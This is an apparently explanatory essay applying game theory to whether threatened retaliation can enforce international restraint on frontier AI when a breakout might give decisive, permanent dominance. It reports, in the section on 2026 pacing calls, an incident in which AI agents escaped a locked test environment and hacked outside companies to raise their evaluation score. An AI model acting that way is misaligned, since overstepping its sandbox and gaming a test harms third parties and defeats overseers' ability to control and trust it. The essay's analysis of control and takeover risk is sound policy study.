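# Decisive strategic advantage and the enforcement of AI restraint by threatened retaliation

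## AI restraint, breakout, and cooperation enforced by retaliation

A restraint agreement on frontier AI is a formal or tacit agreement to keep the most capable AI systems below a stated level of capability. The parties could be firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or states, in practice mainly the United States and China. Firms in one country can ask their government to enforce the terms. States have no such authority above them, so an agreement between states lasts only while each prefers keeping it to breaking it. Usually, each state keeps the agreement because it fears that if it cheats, the others will stop cooperating and leave it worse off. The argument that this mechanism fails for AI is that if one secret advance could make a party permanently dominant, no one would be left who could retaliate, so that party would have no reason to fear cheating.

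### What an agreement would limit

Capability is hard to measure directly, so a treaty would probably have to limit the inputs to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a cap on the scale of AI training, measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a training run uses. Verifiers would track AI chips and check what their owners do with them. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances toward artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban matters because better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues believe their terms would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but concede that new methods could weaken the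 agreement. They see no political will for it yet.

The most important limit here is just short of fully automated AI research. In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, so each generation could speed up the arrival of the next, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes close to proposing this limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he asks for laws that include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

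The main reason to stop there, rather than two years' progress earlier, is that systems near the line are useful for safety work. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying their alignment (whether they do what their makers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and how to build better ones, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He also expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly.

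Going further is risky because progress might then compound, and nobody knows how strongly. Full automation could speed up progress only modestly if chips are scarce or experiments are slow, or it could let a developer make years of ordinary progress in months. A restraint agreement at this level guards against the second possibility.

This choice leaves every party with systems that can almost do the research by themselves. Those systems are valuable for alignment work, but they are just as valuable to a party that decides to cheat. A lower ceiling would leave a larger gap between the permitted level and the dangerous one, but the permitted systems would be less useful for alignment work.

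### Breakout and decisive strategic advantage

A breakout is a party's advance past the agreed level, usually in secret at first. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means a state's rapid move from a permitted programme to a weapon. An AI breakout might begin with a state that signs the agreement but uses its best permitted model in an undeclared data centre to design a successor, which then designs the next model. By the time the other side notices, it may be a few weeks behind or too far behind to catch up.

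An unbridgeable gap of this kind is called a decisive strategic advantage, or DSA. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages great enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The sense that matters for enforcement also requires that this dominance be permanent. A firm whose model is six months ahead of its competitors' has a commercial lead, and a state with better cyberweapons has a military one, but neither has a DSA unless it could also stop its rivals from retaliating and from catching up later. Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from using it, since a holder might choose not to dominate anyone, but a rival deciding whether to trust an agreement can hardly count on that.

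Much of the public debate uses looser terms than "decisive strategic advantage". AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes that humanity delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, describes the lead-up to the deal in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. American analysts insist that if the United States slows down alone, China will carry on and gain "a dangerous strategic advantage". The other side could still respond to an advantage that was dangerous but not decisive, so whether threatened retaliation can enforce restraint depends on which kind a breakout would bring.

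### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy shows 1,171 signatures, and IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment beneath the statement that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so the only way out is to coordinate.

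They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, so that the option exists, but they did not call for a slowdown itself.

The request gained some urgency that month when OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of fast development, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace itself while society strengthened its defences.

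Amodei's September essay discussed that incident and a second worry, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build AI. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which he called the key to verifying any commitment. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though he expected verification to be a serious difficulty there.

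His November sequel made the speed limit more concrete by suggesting a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself, and Amodei said the delay could grow over time. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

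A waiting period is weaker than a strict restraint agreement because it slows the growth of capability without stopping it. Amodei still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The difference matters less for enforcement, because a developer that skips a 90-day wait gains on those who observe it, just as a developer that exceeds a capability ceiling gains on those who stay below it.

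Companies and governments have signed milder commitments than any of these proposals. Six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). At a meeting on December 3, they agreed to have an external auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Six countries and ten AI companies support a separate "Paris call", promising to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed it (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). These pledges cover testing, auditing and control, and none of their reported terms caps AI capability.

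### Why a single round favours defection

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, and the label fits states at least as well. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to stay below the agreed level or go past it, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

| | B stays below the level | B goes past it |
|---|---|---|
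| **A stays below the level** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A goes past it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under mutual restraint, each state gets C = 3. If only one state goes past the level, it gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and its rival gets S = 0. If both go past it, they are in a contested race, which is worth P = 1 to each because it is expensive and dangerous.

Suppose they play once. If B stays below the level, A gets 5 by going past it and 3 by staying below. If B goes past it, A gets 1 by also going past it and 0 by staying below. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and so does B. Both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Promising beforehand to stay below the level doesn't change this, since each gains by breaking the promise.

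### How later rounds can hold an agreement together

States usually interact more than once. If the same two states face the same choice repeatedly, with no known last round, each can make its later choices depend on what the other does now. Under the simplest such strategy, called grim trigger, a state cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. In the example, both states stay below the level until one exceeds it, and they race from the next round on.

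Whether the threat works depends on how much a state cares about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to the next round relative to the current one. With δ = 0.8, a payoff of 3 next round counts as 2.4 now, and the same payoff two rounds ahead counts as 1.92.

State A can now compare two futures. If it keeps the agreement, it gets 3 in every round:

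3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If it breaks the agreement, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every round of the race that follows:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which is 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. With letters in place of the numbers, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

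At δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and defection 9, so the agreement is safe by a wide margin. At δ = 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the agreement collapses. At δ = 0.5, both are worth 6, because cheating gains A 2 points now and loses it 2 points in every later round, and all the later rounds together are worth as much as the present one.

The threat is also credible, which matters as much as its size. Once A has gone past the level and B expects it to stay there, B gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is then B's best reply, so B would carry out the punishment even if it had no desire for revenge.

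Under grim trigger, a single false alarm would end the agreement permanently. Milder versions, in which the states race for a few rounds after a defection and then return to restraint, require more patience. With two rounds of racing, δ has to be at least about 0.62, and with three rounds, at least about 0.54. No threat of a race works at a lower δ than the threat of permanent racing, so where grim trigger fails, a shorter race fails too.

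Slow detection undermines the agreement in the same way as impatience. Suppose a state weights each year at 0.9 of the year before. If its rival detects a breach after one year, δ is 0.9 and the agreement holds easily. If detection takes seven years, δ falls to about 0.48, just under the threshold needed to sustain the agreement.

The general result behind this example is the folk theorem, which applies to players who meet repeatedly with no known end. If they are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to by punishing it. In the example, a state can always secure 1 by racing, and restraint gives it 3, so sufficiently patient states can sustain restraint. The theorem does not predict that they will. Two very patient states could still race forever because each expects the other to race.

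Cooperation enforced by retaliation depends on later rounds in which the injured state can still make the cheat worse off. In the sum above, A gets 5 for defecting, then only 1 in each later round because B races against it. Those low later payoffs are the entire deterrent. A breakout that brought a decisive strategic advantage would end the game at the first defection, which would remove the later rounds and the deterrent with them.

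## The case that retaliation cannot deter a decisive breakout

The argument that retaliation cannot protect an AI restraint agreement has three premises. It is strongest when the parties are states, which have no authority above them.

1. A state can finish a breakout before its rival can stop it.
2. A finished breakout gives that state permanent dominance.
3. A dominated rival cannot punish the state that dominates it.

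If all three hold, a state considering a breakout has no later punishment to fear. Its rival may have threatened to race forever, impose sanctions or go to war, but the rival would have to carry out the threat after losing the means to do so. Both sides can foresee this, so the threat does not deter the breakout.

The conclusion applies only to punishment after a breakout has succeeded. A rival that discovers a breakout in progress and bombs the data centre is preventing dominance, and the argument depends on the unsupported assumption that the rival won't manage this in time. The three premises also don't show that a state would break out. It would do so only if it thought dominance was worth more than staying in the agreement, which it might doubt if it expected to lose control of the AI it built.

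### Why some people accept the premises

The belief that a breakout could succeed before anyone could respond rests on speed and secrecy. AI development is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground and leaves traces in the air. The pseudonymous blogger act65 (2025) points out in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that the work happens inside data centres and its product is a file of model weights. act65 considers the methods for verifying an AI agreement largely speculative, though Scher and colleagues, who propose tracking AI chips, are more hopeful.

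Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a prominent advocate of the view that a breakout would bring permanent dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues place him among the proponents of what they call the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which reconstructs the doctrine from experts' published statements.

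The doctrine starts from automated AI research, whose speed depends on the best available system, so the leader improves faster than its followers and the gap keeps widening. AI might also ease a shortage of chips by designing better ones. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive under these conditions, because it might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

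Next, the leader turns its AI advantage into military power through new weapons, automated factories and cyberattacks. Finally, it uses that power, or the threat of it, to shut down every other AI programme. This makes its dominance permanent, because the others can no longer catch up.

The third premise then follows almost by definition, since a rival that could still inflict serious punishment would not be fully dominated. But this makes the second premise very demanding. A state with nuclear missiles on submarines could retaliate even if its AI were years behind, so a decisive breakout has to defeat nuclear deterrence too. Aschenbrenner claims it would. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he expects better sensors and targeting, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Other proponents expect cyberattacks that disable the retaliatory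 forces. The argument depends more on these forecasts about weapons that do not yet exist than on game theory.

People in this camp differ in how sure they are. Amodei has written only that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In an investor presentation, his company made the bolder claim that whichever firms trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That prediction is about a market and does not imply that a firm would gain power over the state in which it operates.

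Aschenbrenner expects little from mutual threats, as his own plan for restraint shows. He wants the United States to secure a decisive lead before offering China a deal. China would accept limits on AI, and in return the United States would share AI's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. The deal would rest on American dominance. The plan also gives China a reason to act before the lead becomes decisive, and Aschenbrenner himself worries about last-ditch sabotage.

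The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control its superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues add that the winning state might not stay internally stable. But as act65 observes, the doctrine can break an agreement even if it is false, as long as the people deciding whether to cooperate believe it.

### The calculation when dominance is certain

In the running example, suppose state A breaks out while state B holds back, and the breakout is certain to succeed. A gets T = 5 in the first round, as before. A then dominates and gets W = 10 in every later round, while B gets 0. B's threat to race no longer deters A because B cannot carry it out.

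It is easier to compare these futures as averages than as totals. Multiplying a total by (1 − δ) gives the steady per-round payoff that would be worth the same. Permanent restraint, with a total of 3/(1 − δ), is therefore worth 3. A decisive breakout is worth

(1 − δ)T + δW = 5(1 − δ) + 10δ = 5 + 5δ

Breaking out is worth at least 5 for every δ, so it always beats restraint. By the same measure, defecting in the ordinary game, where B can still race, is worth 5 − 4δ.

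| Discount factor δ | Restraint | Defection, then a contested race | Decisive breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1.2 | 9.75 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions because δ is the weight a state puts on everything after the first round. In the ordinary game, the punishment comes after the first round, so a patient state is easier to deter. When a breakout is certain to bring dominance, a patient state is more tempted, because the later rounds hold the benefits of dominance instead. Quicker detection helps only if B learns of the breakout early enough to stop it. Once A is dominant, its position is the same whether B finds out a month later or a year later.

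The prize does not have to be as large as 10. The value of a breakout is a weighted average of T and W, and if both are greater than 3, so is their average. With W = 4, a breakout is worth 5 − δ. Patience now weakens the temptation a little, but never enough to make restraint the better choice. Only if dominating is worth less than mutual restraint can a sufficiently patient state prefer to keep the agreement. The condition is then

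δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − W)

When W = 2, δ must be at least about 0.67. When W = 1, the same as the value of a contested race, the minimum is 0.5, as in the ordinary game.

So a state with little wish to dominate could be a reliable partner if it trusted the other side. Suppose A values dominance at only 2 and has a δ of 0.8. A breakout is worth 2.6 to it, so it prefers restraint at 3. But suppose A suspects that B may be breaking out this round. If B is, A gets 0 forever by holding back, but a contested race worth 1 by breaking out too. Assuming that B will keep the agreement for good if it isn't cheating now, A does better to break out once it puts the chance of cheating above about 29%. B can make the same calculation about A, and knowing that A is nervous gives B another reason to fear a breakout.

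An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing in this position. Both may understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first, so each has an incentive to launch an unfinished system.

### When patience makes conflict more likely

Economists have found a similar reversal in models of ordinary conflict. Game theorists call the influence of later rounds on present choices the shadow of the future, and they usually expect a longer shadow to help cooperation. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modeled conflict over time and showed that a longer shadow can instead harm cooperation. Outcomes in their model became more inefficient when the parties valued the future more, and also when potential growth was faster, initial resources were larger or the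 means of conflict were more effective.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that two rational, well-informed sides could go to war, although people often explain war as the result of one side misjudging the other's strength or acting irrationally. In the short run both sides would rather settle. But if doing better than an opponent today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of winning compound, and settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage.

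In a made-up example, two states share an output of 100 a year. In peacetime each gets 50, but neither trusts the other to disarm, so each spends 15 on weapons and keeps 35. A war would destroy 40 of this year's output. Each side would have an even chance of winning the remaining 60, and from next year the winner would take all 100 and have no rival to arm against.

After paying for its weapons, each state can expect 15 this year if it fights and 35 if it settles. In every later year, it can expect 35 if peace has continued and 50 if it has fought, because it has an even chance of having won everything. By fighting, each state therefore expects to lose 20 this year and gain 15 in each later year. War is the better choice when the discounted later gains, 15δ/(1 − δ), exceed 20, which happens when δ is above about 0.57. Below that, the states settle because they don't care enough about the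 later gains.

An AI breakout that is sure to succeed is a more extreme case. War brings immediate losses, so impatient states avoid it. The breakout in the running example gives a state more than restraint does in the first round and in every later round, so it tempts both impatient and patient states. A government that plans for the next century, normally a good treaty partner, would have the most to gain by cheating. Skaperdas and Syropoulos's result on growth supports the same conclusion, because many people expect advanced AI to speed up growth, which would make the future more worth capturing.

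Time helps with many other shared problems. In a fishery, as act65 explains, fleets meet season after season and can punish a cheat. Overfishing also depletes the fish, so cheating becomes less profitable and everyone can see the damage. Using an AI system doesn't deplete it, and the first to build a sufficiently capable one may just keep extending its lead. A rival may not be able to see that lead at first, and by the time it does, it may have lost the chance to retaliate.

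### Models of a race that ends

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of a race in which everything depends on the first AI. The players are development teams, which could belong to firms or states. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so cutting corners on safety helps it win. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

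A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

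s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears.

When two fully hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because the leading team can tell when its rival is close behind and then cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Inspectors who reveal each side's progress could therefore do harm if an agreement collapses, even though the agreement needs them while it lasts.

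Armstrong and colleagues model a race that teams run only once, so no team can retaliate. They assume that the first AI will be enormously powerful, so the model shows what would follow if the first AI were decisive, but it is not evidence that it would be decisive. They suggest that teams could build trust, merge their projects or agree to take fewer risks, but nothing in the model would make a team keep such an agreement.

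Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add an ending to a repeated game between two countries. They object that the standard model leaves out the basic fact that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives only once and ends the game. By AGI they mean AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

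In their version, each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace in every round. AGI arrives in a given round with a fixed probability, a, whatever the countries choose. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be the one that gets it, but any acceleration exposes both to a shared cost, K, when AGI arrives. Let L be the advantage of being first over being second, and x the chance that a restrained country is first against an accelerating one. With the other letters as in the running example, grim trigger holds the agreement together when

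(C − P)(1 − a)/a + K > a(0.5 − x)L + (1 − a)(T − P)

The left side is the later benefit of restraint and the safety of a slower pace, both of which a country loses by defecting. The right side is what it gains by defecting, either a better chance of being first this round or, if AGI doesn't arrive, one round of extra profit.

With K = 5, x = 0.2 and L = 100, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI in any round is below about 26%. If the advantage of being first is ten times as large, the limit falls to about 8%. Retaliation still deters when AGI is far off, because there will probably be many more rounds in which to punish a cheat, but it weakens as AGI gets closer. This is a problem for an agreement that stops just short of automated AI research, where a party might be only one round away.

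The model probably understates the temptation. In the model, a country that accelerates improves its odds of being first but doesn't make AGI arrive any sooner, while a secret breakout would do both. The losing country also still receives a positive payoff, which is much milder than permanent domination.

### Root's sequence of games

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026), Philip Root examines the competition between the United States and China by starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and adding one complication at a time. In the first version, economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Defecting means damaging the rival's progress as well as protecting one's own.

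Root then introduces "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. These make competition fiercer. A country might accept slower growth than its rival, but if such weapons could be decisive, falling behind could leave it defenceless, which would be much harder to accept.

In Root's analysis, repeating the game adds to the instability, although repetition can make cooperation possible in the textbook prisoner's dilemma. The calculation with certain dominance suggests how this can happen. If a breakthrough permanently changes the balance of power, its rewards come in the later rounds, and they grow larger the further ahead a player looks.

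The possibility of a preemptive strike makes matters even worse. A country that expects its rival to obtain a wonder weapon has a reason to attack while it still can. The rival, expecting the attack, has a reason to hurry or to strike first.

Only Root's last extension points towards cooperation. It adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time through misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems, and these could create the conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. If, for illustration, each round of racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, the countries would have about a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds and a 36% chance of getting through twenty. A patient country would then have good reason to avoid a long race, even if its rival could never punish it. Cooperation returns in this game because the countries share a danger, and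 Root does not find that repeated play alone would restore it.

### What the opposing positions deny

Supporters of inspection and supporters of threatened sabotage both reject the premise that a breakout would be over before anyone could respond. Supporters of inspection argue that if inspectors detect the breakout early enough, the other state can restart its own programme and keep up. Supporters of threatened sabotage would use the time to disable the project before it succeeds. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

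Those who rely on fear of a shared catastrophe to maintain restraint can accept that a breakout would be quick and that nobody could punish it. They argue that the state breaking out would still not be better off, because it might lose control of its own AI and be destroyed along with everyone else. In the running example, this risk lowers the expected value of W, and the agreement can survive if that value falls far enough below 3.

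Sceptics deny that a lead in AI would bring permanent dominance. Governments might also make such dominance less likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If a breakout might not be decisive, the state attempting it risks facing a rival that can still retaliate, and the calculation that assumes certain dominance leaves out this risk.

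## Which folk-theorem conditions a decisive breakout breaks

The folk theorem is the usual reason for expecting retaliation to protect an agreement, but it holds only under certain conditions. Several of them still hold after a decisive breakout, but the breakout violates the assumption behind the term "repeated game", that the players face the same choices and payoffs in every round. This section uses two countries, A and B, with the payoffs of the running example.

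### The theorem

The theorem depends on each player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the running example, the minmax payoff is 1, which a country gets by racing.

In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version for two players who discount the future. If some pattern of play gives each player an average payoff above its minmax payoff, then at every δ above some threshold below 1, the players have an equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no player could gain by changing its strategy at any point, even after someone has cheated. It therefore cannot depend on threats that a player would be better off not carrying out.

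James Friedman had published a simpler result in 1971. It covers outcomes that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the one-shot game, and players punish cheating by playing that equilibrium forever. In the running example, the two results cover the same outcomes because a contested race is both the one-shot equilibrium and the worst that either country can do to the other. The grim-trigger calculation, with its threshold of 0.5, is a numerical example of Friedman's result.

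Mutual restraint is only one of the outcomes that patient countries could sustain. Suppose A always stays below the level while B goes past it every other round, without gaining any lasting advantage. If both are very patient, A averages about 1.5 and B about 4. This is a bad deal for A, but still better than the 1 it would get from a race, so the threat of a race could sustain this arrangement too. Rasmusen (1992) summarises the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. Permanent racing is another of them, so the theorem does not guarantee restraint even when every condition holds.

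### The conditions one at a time

The game must have no known last round. If both countries knew which round was last, the threat to retaliate couldn't deter defection in that round, and so couldn't deter it in any earlier round either. A breakout doesn't create an end date that both countries can foresee, so this condition formally holds. But a breakout still weakens it, because the country that breaks out chooses the last round in which its rival can respond, and only that country knows which round it is.

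The players must also be patient. A breakout does not violate this condition, because governments can still value the future highly. But if a breakout is certain to bring dominance, patience makes it more tempting.

Fudenberg and Maskin assumed that players can see what the others did in earlier rounds. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) relaxed this assumption, so that players see only public signals that depend partly on chance. Its main requirement is that players can use the signals to tell one player's cheating from another's. Counts of AI chips in each country might meet this requirement. An anonymous wave of AI-run cyberattacks that either country could have launched would not, because nobody would know whom to punish.

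Imperfect signals can be enough to enforce restraint, because a patient player will avoid even a small chance of setting off a long punishment. But the signals have to arrive while punishment is still possible, and a secret breakout makes that harder.

The punishment also has to be credible, which is harder when it hurts the punisher more than the cheat. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher loses 2 in every round that it holds the cheat to 0. It will do this only if it expects a worse punishment for refusing, and whoever imposes that punishment must be threatened too. This chain of threats eventually fails because players discount the future, so each round added to a punishment deters less than the one before. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is for both to punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation. If either refuses, the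 count starts again.

An AI restraint agreement doesn't need anything this elaborate, since racing is already B's best reply to a rival that races. A decisive breakout undermines B's ability to punish.

A reputation for irrational revenge can't restore the threat of retaliation after a decisive breakout. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long game with a known end, cooperation can survive if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy" and will punish even when doing so is against its own interests. That belief makes up for a lack of will to punish, but a dominated country may have no means of punishing, however much it wants revenge.

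For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add the condition that the set of possible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. Payoffs can then vary separately, so the players can reward those who carried out a punishment without also rewarding the cheat.

Their counterexample is a game in which three players always receive the same payoff. Each chooses between two options, and everyone gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players could hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they would get 0 themselves. No subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, which is what they would average if each chose by tossing a fair coin.

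The United States, China and a third country with its own AI programme would probably have separate enough interests to meet the condition, and a breakout does not change that. They may not even need to meet it, because Friedman's result holds without it for any number of players. If all three prefer restraint to a race, the threat of a race can be enough to sustain restraint.

### A game with two situations

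An ordinary repeated game cannot represent a lasting change in power. The simplest game that can represent one has two situations, parity and dominance. Game theorists call these situations "states", a term that here does not mean governments.

At parity, A and B choose between staying below the agreed level and going past it, with the usual payoffs. If both stay below, or both go past, they remain at parity. If only one goes past, it gets 5 in that round and is dominant from the next round on. The dominant country then gets 10 in every round and the other gets 0, whatever either does. Dominance is an absorbing state, meaning the game never leaves it.

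| Situation | A's minmax payoff | Can the situation change? |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | Yes, if one country goes past the level alone |
| A is dominant | 10 | No |
| B is dominant | 0 | No |

At parity, B can hold A's payoff to 1 by racing. But under an agreement B is holding back, and would start to race only in the round after A cheats. By then A's minmax payoff is 10, more than A could ever have got from restraint.

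Mutual restraint can't last even one round in this game. Suppose B holds back now. If A breaks out, its average payoff is 5 + 5δ, as before. If A waits, it gets 3 now and can at best break out next round, which is worth less. Suppose instead that B breaks out. If A holds back, it gets 0 forever, but if it races, it gets 1 and stays at parity. So A does better by going past the level whatever B does, and whatever either country has promised to do later.

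The same is true of B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race in every round. The ordinary repeated game also has this equilibrium, along with many others, but the possibility of certain and permanent dominance eliminates the others at every value of δ.

### Folk theorems for games that change

In a stochastic game, play changes the situation. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953, and economists use them to study investment and the extraction of exhaustible resources. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) defines a class of games in which play can leave only one situation, and the parity game belongs to this class.

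Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, showed that stochastic games with very patient players have much in common with ordinary repeated games, even though players have many more ways to cheat. The folk theorem requires that the starting state not affect the long-run average payoffs players can reach or their long-run minmax payoffs. It also requires the set of payoffs to have full dimension.

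*Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011) extended the result to players who see only public signals of each other's actions. The extension also requires the long-run equilibrium payoffs to be the same wherever the game starts, which is true, for example, if play can eventually get from any situation to any other, whatever fixed rules the players follow.

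The reason for this requirement is easier to see if dominance can fade. Suppose that after each round of A's dominance there is a probability r that B recovers. The two are then back at parity, and they race forever. The average value to A of becoming dominant is

D = (10(1 − δ) + rδ)/(1 − δ(1 − r))

and a breakout is worth 5(1 − δ) + δD. If r is 0.1, dominance lasts ten rounds on average, and restraint is the better choice once δ is above about 0.97. If r is 0.5, dominance lasts two rounds on average, and the threshold is about 0.89.

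For any r above 0, D approaches 1 as δ approaches 1. A very patient country cares mostly about the endless race that follows once its dominance ends, so retaliation deters it even though the punishment might be a long time coming. If r is 0, D is 10 at every δ. A sufficiently patient country therefore values dominance that lasts for centuries very differently from permanent dominance, even though the two might look much the same to the people living under them.

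Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, note that the assumptions behind these folk theorems rule out games with several absorbing states that have different equilibrium payoffs. The parity game has two such states, one for each possible winner. They also describe Fudenberg and Yamamoto's version, which requires that all the players but one always have some chance of moving the game to any state they want. For AI, this would mean that the victims of a breakout could still restore parity, which a decisive strategic advantage rules out by definition.

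A game that fails these conditions might still allow cooperation, since the theorems give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. But in some games, more patience can make cooperation impossible. In one of Renault and Ziliotto's examples, two players can cooperate only if each ends up with an average of exactly one half. The only way to do this is for one player to take everything for N rounds and the other to take everything from then on, which gives equal shares only if δ^N = 0.5. Cooperation is therefore possible at δ = 0.5, at about 0.71 and at about 0.79, but not at values in between. This pattern continues all the way up to 1, so there is no level of patience above which cooperation is always possible.

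### Whether a race is a punishment

The running example gives each country a payoff of 1 in every round of a contested race, as if the race went on forever with no winner. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a breakout brings dominance. If a country can become dominant by getting ahead, a race between two countries will probably end with one of them dominant.

A race is then also a lottery. If it ended at once and each country had an even chance of getting 10 or 0, it would be worth 5 to each, while restraint is worth only 3. A would prefer the race, so B's threat to race would not deter it. The problem remains even if B detects the breakout on the first day, because the usual punishment is a race.

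So racing punishes a cheat only if the costs and risks of racing cancel most of the prize's value. The example assumes they cancel four-fifths of it, reducing it from 5 to 1. Several things could make them that large.

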